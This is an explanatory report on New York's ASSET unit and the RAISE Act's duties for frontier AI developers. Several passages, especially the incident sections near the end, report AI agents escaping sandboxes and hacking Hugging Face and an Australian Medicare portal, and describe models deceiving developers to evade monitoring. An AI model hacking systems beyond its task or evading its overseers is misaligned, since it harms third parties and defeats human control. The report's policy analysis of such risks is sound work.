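# New York's ASSET unit: how the attorney general will enforce AI safety law from 2027

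## What the ASSET unit is and why New York created it

The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (the ASSET unit) is the New York attorney general's team for enforcing the state's laws on artificial intelligence. Attorney General Letitia James announced it on November 17, 2026, about six weeks before the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act requires companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish basic facts about those models and report serious safety incidents to the state. The largest of these companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The attorney general can sue the largest companies if they break these rules.

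Besides bringing lawsuits under the RAISE Act, the unit will draft policy proposals and lend technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Its subjects include consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. The laws it can use cover chatbots, data security, deceptive business practices, intimate images and AI performers in advertisements, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Most businesses that could break one of these laws have never trained a large AI model.

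An older case gives an idea of why other investigators might want technical help. In January 2026 James was investigating Instacart, a grocery-delivery company, over an allegation that it charged shoppers significantly different prices for the same product, as Axios reported in *Spotlight on New York* (2026). To prove something like that, an investigator may have to work out what a pricing algorithm did and which data it used, and a lawyer trained in consumer fraud may not know how. (The reports on the ASSET unit do not connect it with the Instacart case.)

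The unit sits within the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, which brings cases against businesses over matters such as consumer fraud and antitrust. It will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, which already handles online privacy and data breaches. The unit's leader, Cristy Phillips, was special counsel to the division.

The unit's eventual size is unclear. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) called Phillips the "incoming leader" and reported that hiring was under way, but neither EconoTimes nor Fox-Sowell gave a budget, a headcount or a date for completing the team. Fox-Sowell cited a November survey by the national association of state chief information officers, in which 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. These figures are weak evidence about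 a team of enforcement lawyers, because those officials mostly direct their own governments' use of AI, but they suggest that a state can announce an AI office well before it has the staff to run it.

### What a state attorney general does

Every US state has an attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, who defends it against lawsuits and sues on the public's behalf, often to stop a company from cheating or endangering consumers. Much of the New York attorney general's work against businesses is civil, and locally elected district attorneys bring most criminal cases in the state. *Making their case* (Clukey, 2026), an article on the 2026 candidates, fairly described the post as the state's "top law enforcement role", though the phrase could suggest that the attorney general mostly prosecutes criminals.

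A civil action is a lawsuit in which the court can order a party to pay money or change its conduct, but cannot send anyone to prison. The attorney general files a complaint, the company answers it, and each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. To win, the state generally has to show that its account is more likely true than not, a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The court can then impose a civil penalty, which the company pays to the state and not to the people it harmed. Many cases settle before a judge decides them.

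Only the attorney general can go to court to enforce the RAISE Act's main duties. The amended text, which the New York State Senate has published, creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue a developer for violating the Act. That person may still sue under other laws, which the Act does not change.

New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, and the Act does not require the governor's consent to a lawsuit. A governor therefore could not use the Act to stop the attorney general from suing an AI company that was opening offices in the state, nor make the attorney general sue a company the governor wanted punished.

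### Which companies the RAISE Act covers

Three definitions in the Act determine who must do what. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. "General-purpose" means that the developer trained the model on broad data and designed it for general output, and that people can adapt it to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts the model's behavior), so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

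A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second, roughly the scale of a modern data-center AI chip, would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Ten thousand such chips running continuously would need about 116 days. A hospital that buys a chatbot, or a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model, uses far less computation than that.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun to train one and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify. A company can therefore fall under the Act before its model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it, so a small laboratory counts as large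 if its parent company's revenue exceeds the threshold.

The RAISE Act's revenue threshold has caused some confusion. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, wrote that the law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes it the same way. The law firm Davis Polk more precisely describes two tiers, with the heaviest duties on large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general can bring a civil action for penalties under the Act only against large frontier developers. The ASSET unit therefore has few possible defendants under the Act. Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register.

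Neither company has its headquarters in New York, but the Act applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

### Who registers developers and who sues them

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the RAISE Act day to day. It is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT reports to the department's superintendent, whom the governor appoints, so the governor's administration collects the information and the attorney general, who is elected separately, brings the lawsuits.

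A large frontier developer would register with DIGIT by filing a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and would pay a share of the state's costs of administering the Act. Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule, it would send a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It would also report any critical safety incident to DIGIT, normally within 72 hours. DIGIT would review the report and may pass it to other government bodies. The Act requires DIGIT to consider sending such reports and summaries to the attorney general "as appropriate", but doesn't require it to send them. If the attorney general concludes that the company reported late, made a misleading statement or broke its own safety plan, the case can go to court.

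The weakest point of the arrangement is probably that the ASSET unit can sue, but the confidential reports that might show a violation go to another agency, DIGIT. The unit can also draw on what developers publish, consumer complaints and tips from employees, and the two offices can cooperate closely. James stood beside Governor Kathy Hochul in September when Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, a sign of goodwill. Still, much depends on what DIGIT decides to pass on.

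DIGIT can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, and it has some enforcement power of its own. After notice and a hearing, it can penalize a company that fails to register, files false information or does not pay its share of the costs. The penalty for the filing failures is $1,000 a day. Penalties for breaking the Act's central safety and reporting duties require a lawsuit by the attorney general. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the amended Act gives the Department of Financial Services "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", which is right about rulemaking but needs qualifying on enforcement.

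Large frontier developers pay for the Department of Financial Services to administer the Act. The Act contains no separate levy for the attorney general's office, so the ASSET unit presumably draws on that office's ordinary budget.

### How the law and the unit came about

The unit will enforce an amended version of the RAISE Act. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the original bill, which the legislature passed in 2025. Hochul objected in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it only after legislators agreed to change it. New York governors commonly sign bills this way, and the legislature passes the agreed changes in its next session. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul's opening proposal copied California's frontier AI law, SB 53, almost word for word,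 and that legislative leaders then won back some stronger provisions. The amendments also moved the start date from ninety days after enactment to the beginning of 2027, giving the state longer to prepare.

The main dates are these:

- December 19, 2025: Hochul signed the original RAISE Act.
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signed the amendments, which repealed the original text and put a new one in its place.
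- September 21, 2026: Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, its deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company.
- November 10, 2026: DIGIT opened its registration portal.
- November 17, 2026: James announced the ASSET unit.
- January 1, 2027: The RAISE Act takes effect. Large frontier developers must have registered by this date.

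The legislature wrote in the law itself that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provided information that was consistent and sufficient to protect the public. It therefore wanted to make disclosure mandatory and standardized. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also cited warnings about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a growing consensus among experts that the chance to address severe risks through policy might soon pass.

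By the autumn of 2026, supporters could cite real incidents. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, described the September announcement alongside several cases in which developers' AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Executives of major AI companies had also called for a slowdown that month. Hochul gave a political reason too, calling President Donald Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility". A week before the announcement, James's office had issued an alert about its whistleblower portal, inviting technology workers to report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

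These reasons for having a law don't fully explain why the attorney general needed a special unit. James could have left the RAISE Act to the Bureau of Internet and Technology, and said in the announcement only that new technologies "should never come at the expense of New Yorkers' safety and privacy". Most likely, the office needed people who understand model evaluations and security practices well enough to argue with a developer's engineers about whether the company has followed its own safety plan. Several new AI laws were also arriving within months of each other, including one on chatbot features for children that takes effect in June 2027.

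### The 2026 election and the unit's future

James announced the unit two weeks after winning reelection. James, who first won the office in 2018, defeated the Republican Saritha Komatireddy, a former federal prosecutor, according to WAMC's *New York Attorney General James wins reelection to third term* (2026). Partial, unofficial returns in *Hochul, DiNapoli and James head toward comfortable victories in New York* (2026) gave James more than 65% of the vote among the major candidates. Hochul kept the governorship in what de Castro's *Democrats sweep races for New York State leadership* (2026) described as a Democratic sweep.

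James's next four-year term starts the day the RAISE Act comes into force, and the governor whose administration runs DIGIT is staying too. If Komatireddy had won, a new attorney general would have taken over that day, with an unfinished unit that someone else had designed. Unless James leaves early, the unit should have the same political backing until the end of 2030.

After that, the unit's position is less secure. The RAISE Act gives the power to sue to "the attorney general" and does not mention the ASSET unit. James set up the unit as part of her office's internal organization, so a later attorney general could presumably merge it into another bureau or close it without asking the legislature. The office would still have the power to sue but might lose the people who know how to use it.

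### Reactions to the announcement

Fox-Sowell quoted only James, and EconoTimes included no response from a developer, an industry group or a critic. Fox-Sowell wrote that a dedicated enforcement team "adds a different dimension" to state oversight of AI, while other states have mostly been appointing officials and writing policies. The trade publication Compliance Week, in *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026), presented the unit as part of a wider crackdown by the states.

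The closest thing to an opposing view is a White House official's criticism of state AI laws in general, made in September when Hochul announced DIGIT's first hire. The official told Spangler by email that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states should not set national policy. Hochul's spokesperson answered that the governor would use every available tool to keep New Yorkers safe.

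## What the RAISE Act requires of AI developers

The RAISE Act is mainly a disclosure law. It requires the largest developers to follow safety plans they write themselves, and no state official decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

The version of the law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Senate Bill 8828, which Hochul signed in March 2026. Articles online still describe the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, which banned some releases outright and set maximum penalties ten times as high.

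### Trying the definitions on some companies

A company's duties depend on the computing power it has used in training, its revenue in the previous year, and whether its model has a link with New York. OpenAI is clearly covered because it trains general-purpose models on an enormous scale, its revenue is far above $500 million, and anyone in the state can use ChatGPT.

A hypothetical start-up has raised $2 billion from investors and used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. In 2026 it sold $40 million of subscriptions, some of them in New York. It meets the compute test and has the New York link but falls short of the revenue test, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. During 2027 it must publish a short report with each release, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It doesn't need a frontier AI framework and doesn't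 have to register. If its revenue reached $600 million in 2027, the full set of duties would begin on January 1, 2028, even if the model had not changed.

The bill's sponsors had wanted a test based on what a company spends on computing rather than its revenue. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) pointed out that many AI developers attract millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and that a spending test would also have covered developers in countries like China, which tend to have lower revenue. Revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a developer's models are, though a revenue test does spare young companies some paperwork.

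A Manhattan bank with $20 billion in revenue that answers customers' questions with a model it rents from OpenAI has none of these duties. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The bank's position is a little less clear if it downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it. The compute count for the model includes the original training run, so the bank would be modifying a frontier model. However, the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The bank itself would have used very little, so on the most natural reading the Act would not cover it.

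For the Act to apply, the model itself, not just the company, must have a link to New York, meaning that it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A public chatbot has that link as soon as New Yorkers can use it. A model that a company runs only for its own staff in California, on computers in Texas, may not have one, in which case the Act would not apply to it. An engineer working on that model from an office in Manhattan would probably create the link.

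The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State, but only for academic research on AI models. The exemption would cover Columbia if it trained a frontier model for a research project, but probably not if it then sold access to the model. A university in Massachusetts gets no exemption, though the 2025 bill would have given it one. The Act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium through which New York research institutions share computing power, without limiting the exemption to research. Government agencies fall outside the Act because its definition of a "person" covers only individuals, businesses and other nongovernmental groups.

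### The frontier AI framework

Only large frontier developers need a frontier AI framework. It deals with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

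- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Much of what worries people about AI falls outside this definition. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, would probably not qualify, because the harm would not come from a single incident. A collapse in share prices would probably not qualify either, because the Act does not count lost equity value as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

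The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles ten subjects:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
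5. using third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a change to a model is big enough to require a new public report;
7. securing unreleased model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which would let a thief run a copy;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that its staff carry all this out;
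10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The thresholds probably matter most. If a company sets one at the point where a model could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen, it would have to describe how it tests for that ability and what it does if a model has it. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so a competitor could set a much higher one and still meet the requirement.

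The requirement on third parties is also weak. A company must describe how it uses outside testers, but the Act does not say how many are enough, how independent they must be or how much access they should get. The description could therefore be accurate even if the only outside testing was a week's work by one friendly consultant.

According to City & State, legislators added the words "in detail" to Hochul's proposal and required the plans to explain how a developer will "handle" risks rather than just "approach" them. A judge may not see much difference between the two verbs. The requirement for detail looks more useful, because the attorney general can seek a penalty when a company fails to publish a compliant document, and a framework of generalities is arguably not compliant.

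A company must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. It does not need permission to make the change, and the Act does not require the justification to be good. A company that dropped a safeguard because its rivals had released similar models without it would seem to comply by publishing that reason.

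The thirty days also mean that a company could loosen a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. An attentive reader might notice signs of the change in the report that must accompany the model, but the Act does not settle which version of the framework the company had to follow in the meantime.

### The report that comes with each release

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report, which could fit on one page for a smaller developer, must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use.

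A large frontier developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for the model, their results, the extent to which it involved outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include these in a system card or model card, which AI companies often publish with a new model to describe its abilities and test results. A company that already publishes thorough system cards may therefore have little new to write, but it must publish the required information no later than the model's release.

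For this purpose, releasing a model means making it available to a third party. Internal use does not count, nor does giving outsiders access mainly so they can help develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore use a powerful new model internally for months without publishing anything about it, though a large developer would have to send DIGIT confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks.

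Developers also have some discretion over when an update requires a new report. A large developer sets its own criteria for deciding that a model has changed substantially, and must explain them in its framework. Smaller developers have no framework, and the Act gives them no criterion. AI companies make frequent, small updates to their models, so a company that defines minor changes broadly could go a long time between reports.

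### False statements and redactions

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework.

The ban also covers statements made outside the documents that the Act requires. If a chief executive told an interviewer that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, and the company's own tests had found that it could, that statement might break the law. The 2025 bill covered only statements and omissions in or about the required documents, and only when the company made them "knowingly". The 2026 text drops the word "knowingly" but also drops omissions, so a company that kept quiet about a bad test result would break the law only if its silence made something else it said misleading,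 or if a required summary should have included the result.

The act makes an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that sincerely believed its model was harmless but had not tested it would meet the first condition but perhaps not the second. A company that ran careful tests and missed something should be protected. This seems a sensible standard, since experts disagree about how to measure these risks and an honest assessment may look wrong a year later.

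Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The 2025 bill gave the attorney general a right to see a company's safety plan on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The 2026 text has no equivalent. DIGIT may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks, but the Act doesn't specify that these copies must be unredacted.

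### Registration, owners and the fee

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with DIGIT and paid its share of the state's costs. The statement lists the company's names, the addresses of its head office and New York offices, and three people officials can contact with questions.

The developer must also identify its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, it must list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company or did at some point in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, it must list only those who own 50% or more. A listed company whose largest shareholder held 20% would therefore name nobody, while a private laboratory would have to name most of its big investors.

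A company renews its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially. A private laboratory that raises money often may therefore have to renew before the two years are up, whenever a new investor's stake crosses 5%.

The Act requires the Department of Financial Services to set the fee by dividing the costs of administering the law among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". It does not specify whether a share depends on revenue, computing power or something else. If the costs came to $10 million a year (an invented figure) and five companies split them equally, each would pay $2 million, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

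DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but only once the Act takes effect on January 1, so a missing list in December would not mean that nobody had registered. Coverage of the portal's first days, including EconoTimes's on November 18, named no registered company. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) observed that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company that the law covers. Chip Dispatch wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic must register, presumably applying the Act's definitions itself.

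### Safety is left to the developer

A large developer cannot lawfully operate a frontier model in the state without registering, which makes registration somewhat like a license. But developers don't have to include anything about a model's safety in the disclosure statement, and the Act gives DIGIT no power to refuse a company because its model seems dangerous. A company whose own tests showed a serious risk could file its form, pay its share, publish a summary of the results and release the model, if its framework allowed this.

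That last condition gives the law some force, because the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer does not comply with its own framework. Suppose a framework commits the company to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold until two outside teams have checked its safeguards. If the company releases such a model after only one team has checked them, it has broken the law, even if the model never hurts anyone. California's similar law has required frameworks of this kind since January 2026, and the RAISE Act will let New York's attorney general hold companies to them too. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, Hochul described the law as "holding the biggest developers accountable for their safety and transparency protocols". That description is accurate, though the developers write those protocols themselves.

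Companies may respond to the law by promising less. A framework that names a threshold and a consequence creates a legal risk for the company, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" creates hardly any. The law discourages vague promises by requiring detail and publication, which lets journalists and researchers compare companies' frameworks and ask why a promise has disappeared. It is hard to predict whether these requirements will outweigh the incentive to be vague.

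*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, so compulsory transparency is the right place to start. The speed of change is a reason not to write detailed tests into a statute. A safety test written into law in 2023 would probably be outdated by now, whereas a company can revise its framework in a week. It is a weaker argument against a general duty not to release a model that the company knows to be dangerous, because that duty would not go out of date.

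In September, Governor Hochul said that New York could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported. A kill switch requirement would most likely need a new law, because DIGIT probably could not impose one by itself. Its power to write rules covers carrying out the existing Act, and the additions it may consider under the Act concern reporting and publication.

### From the 2025 bill to the 2026 text

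The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and "deploy" included using the model inside the company. The bill also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities.

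| | 2025 bill (repealed) | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding year |
| Distilled models | Included if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Human harm that counts | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
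| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Dangerous releases | Ban on releases posing an unreasonable risk | No ban |
| Records of safety tests | Enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Short transparency report, truthfulness, incident reports |
| Registration and fee | None | Required of large frontier developers |
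| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |

Law firms' summaries have not always made clear how much the act changed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the revenue test, the lower penalties and the later start date as changes, and describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. That description is fair, but the list omits the end of the ban on dangerous releases, which was surely the biggest change. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts the computing threshold among the additions, although the 2025 bill already had a threshold of 10^26 operations.

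The two main documents are more alike than the rest of the table might suggest. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that they have a lot in common conceptually, though the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. The 2026 text is stricter than the 2025 bill in some ways. It counts smaller disasters, includes more kinds of false statement and imposes some duties on developers that the earlier bill would not have covered.

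Hochul's stated reason for the amendments was that the bill was not specific enough. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her approval message, which presented them as "certain clarifications", including frameworks with standardized criteria. This explains some of the changes. The ten subjects tell a company more about what to write than the old protocol did, and "unreasonable risk" would have left developers unsure which risks counted, though courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to businesses. But vagueness can't explain why the maximum penalty fell by 90%, since a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million fine.

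Berman and Oberfield, both lawyers, gave more weight to pressure from industry. They wrote that Hochul softened the bill because technology companies and others pressed their views aggressively, and they called the remaining penalties "modest". In a statement the New York State Senate published at the signing, the bill's sponsors likewise accused technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill the bill or water it down.

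Industry publicly argued for consistency between states. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, welcomed the changes because they brought the Act largely into line with California's law and gave companies clearer expectations across states in the absence of federal action. Consistency is a good reason to share definitions and report formats, since a company can then write one framework for both states. It is a less convincing reason to drop the release ban, because a company could have declined to release a dangerous model in New York without breaking any rule in California.

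The sponsors accepted the deal and called it a win. City & State reported that Hochul had at first treated a near copy of California's law as her best offer, and the two sides seemed stuck. Hochul could have vetoed the bill, so the sponsors may have been choosing between a weaker law and none. Bores argued that the result showed California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes pointed to the new oversight office, which has broader authority than its counterpart in California.

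## Which AI incidents must be reported, and how fast

From January 1, 2027, a frontier developer must normally report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. The term is narrower than it sounds and would probably have excluded most of the AI incidents that alarmed people in 2026, including one in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website.

### The details of "catastrophic risk"

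Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. In the text published by the New York State Senate, deaths and serious injuries count together toward the threshold of more than 50 people, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The $1 billion threshold for property damage applies to a single incident, so twelve cyberattacks that each did $100 million of damage would not pass it unless a court treated them as one. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data might count.

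The model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, not be its main cause. The risk can also come from developing, storing or using a model, so even an unreleased model can pose one.

The three routes to that harm (help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and evading control) allow different amounts of human involvement. Expert-level help with a weapon counts even if people do everything else themselves, but a cyberattack or crime counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

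The oversight condition leaves a large gap. A criminal gang could use a frontier model to attack a chain of hospitals, choosing the targets and approving each step, and do $2 billion of damage. The attack probably wouldn't fit the definition, because people supervised it. A lawyer could argue that a model tricked into ignoring its safeguards has evaded its developer's control, but that stretches the wording, because the gang, not the model, evaded that control.

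The exclusion for information that people could find elsewhere applies only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its chatbot's advice on pathogens by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The Act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

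A catastrophic risk is something that might happen, while a critical safety incident has already happened. The Act lists four kinds:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
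- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Stolen weights and loss of control must be reported only if someone is injured as a result. One injured person is enough, and the injury need not be serious. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the Act would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to an injury. The injury could happen months later in another country, and the developer might never learn that it was connected to the theft.

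The Act doesn't define "loss of control". An AI agent that ignored an order to stop and kept running factory machinery until it crushed a worker's hand would surely qualify, but not if it had wrecked the machinery without injuring anyone.

The law is less clear about how much harm a catastrophe must involve. On the most natural reading, a catastrophic risk has materialized only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage has passed $1 billion. A broader reading would count smaller harm if a risk of that size had begun to materialize, for example if a model helped make a pathogen that killed three people before doctors contained it. DIGIT could settle the question by regulation, but a court might reject the broader reading.

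Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm, so it is the only one that works as an early warning. It covers only deception of the developer, so a model that lied to a customer would not qualify. The developer must also judge whether the behavior demonstrates "materially increased" catastrophic risk, but the Act doesn't specify what the increase is measured against or how strong the evidence must be.

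### How fast a developer must report

The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. The Act joins these triggers with "or" and doesn't specify that the earlier one governs, but the second would be pointless if a company could wait for its lawyers to finish a formal finding. Weekends count, so a company that learned the key facts at 6 p.m. on a Friday would have until 6 p.m. on Monday.

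Neither trigger applies while the evidence is in a log that no one has read. The reporting section does not require developers to look for incidents, though a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer identifies them.

The report can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but this section of the law does not require it to. Developers may eventually be able to meet the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if DIGIT approves one.

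If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. The authority need not be DIGIT. This duty applies only to critical safety incidents. If an agent had taken over a hospital's drug pumps but had not yet harmed a patient, the loss of control would not by itself count as one, so the Act's 24-hour duty would not apply unless the agent had also deceived its developer. The developer would still have good reason to call the hospital, and other laws might require it to.

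Members of the public can report incidents through the same system. DIGIT must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Outsiders sometimes learn of an incident before the developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

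Large frontier developers must send DIGIT a summary of their assessments of internal-use risk every three months, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The state could therefore learn of a dangerous model months before the public does. However, DIGIT receives only summaries, and only of assessments the company has made. The Act also doesn't define "internal use", so a company might argue that testing a model doesn't count.

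### Who can see the reports

DIGIT may pass the reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general's office, but it must restrict access to reports on internal use to authorized staff. The public will see very little of the reports because the RAISE Act exempts critical safety incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which normally lets anyone request state records. The exemption also covers copies that DIGIT passes to other agencies. A developer may still publish its own report.

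The exemption for internal-use summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to assessments submitted under section 1421 of the General Business Law, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A restatement of the Act by IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk-management guidance, repeats the reference without comment. A journalist who wanted the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them. A judge would probably apply the exemption as the legislature evidently intended, and the Freedom of Information Law separately exempts trade secrets.

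Starting on January 1, 2028, DIGIT must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed and any changes to the Act that it recommends. The Act doesn't expressly require DIGIT to publish the report. Anonymity may be hard to preserve with so few companies. If there were only two incidents in a year, even a short description might reveal which developer was responsible, so DIGIT might give little more than a count.

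### Would the Medicare breach have counted?

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out the timeline from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI told the agency responsible that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

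The RAISE Act was not in force at the time. If the same thing happened in 2027, the Act would apply only if the model was a frontier model with a link to New York. OpenAI is plainly a frontier developer, but the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, and the published timeline doesn't indicate where it ran or whether a public version of the same model was available in New York.

If the Act did apply, the breach would still have to fit one of the four kinds of incident:

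| Kind of incident | Does the breach fit? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | No. The agent entered a government server, and nobody is reported to have taken OpenAI's weights | Theft of the weights, leading to an injury |
| Catastrophe | No. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the three routes, but the harm was far too small | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
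| Loss of control | Arguably there was one, but it injured nobody | One physical injury |
| Deception | Not on the public evidence. The agent broke into someone else's system | Proof that it had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring, in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk |

Loss of control is the closest category. An agent asked to research medical spending hacked a government portal, which most people would call a loss of control. But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" and its direct implications "minor". Even access to a million patient records, though far worse for Australians, would not have been a bodily injury.

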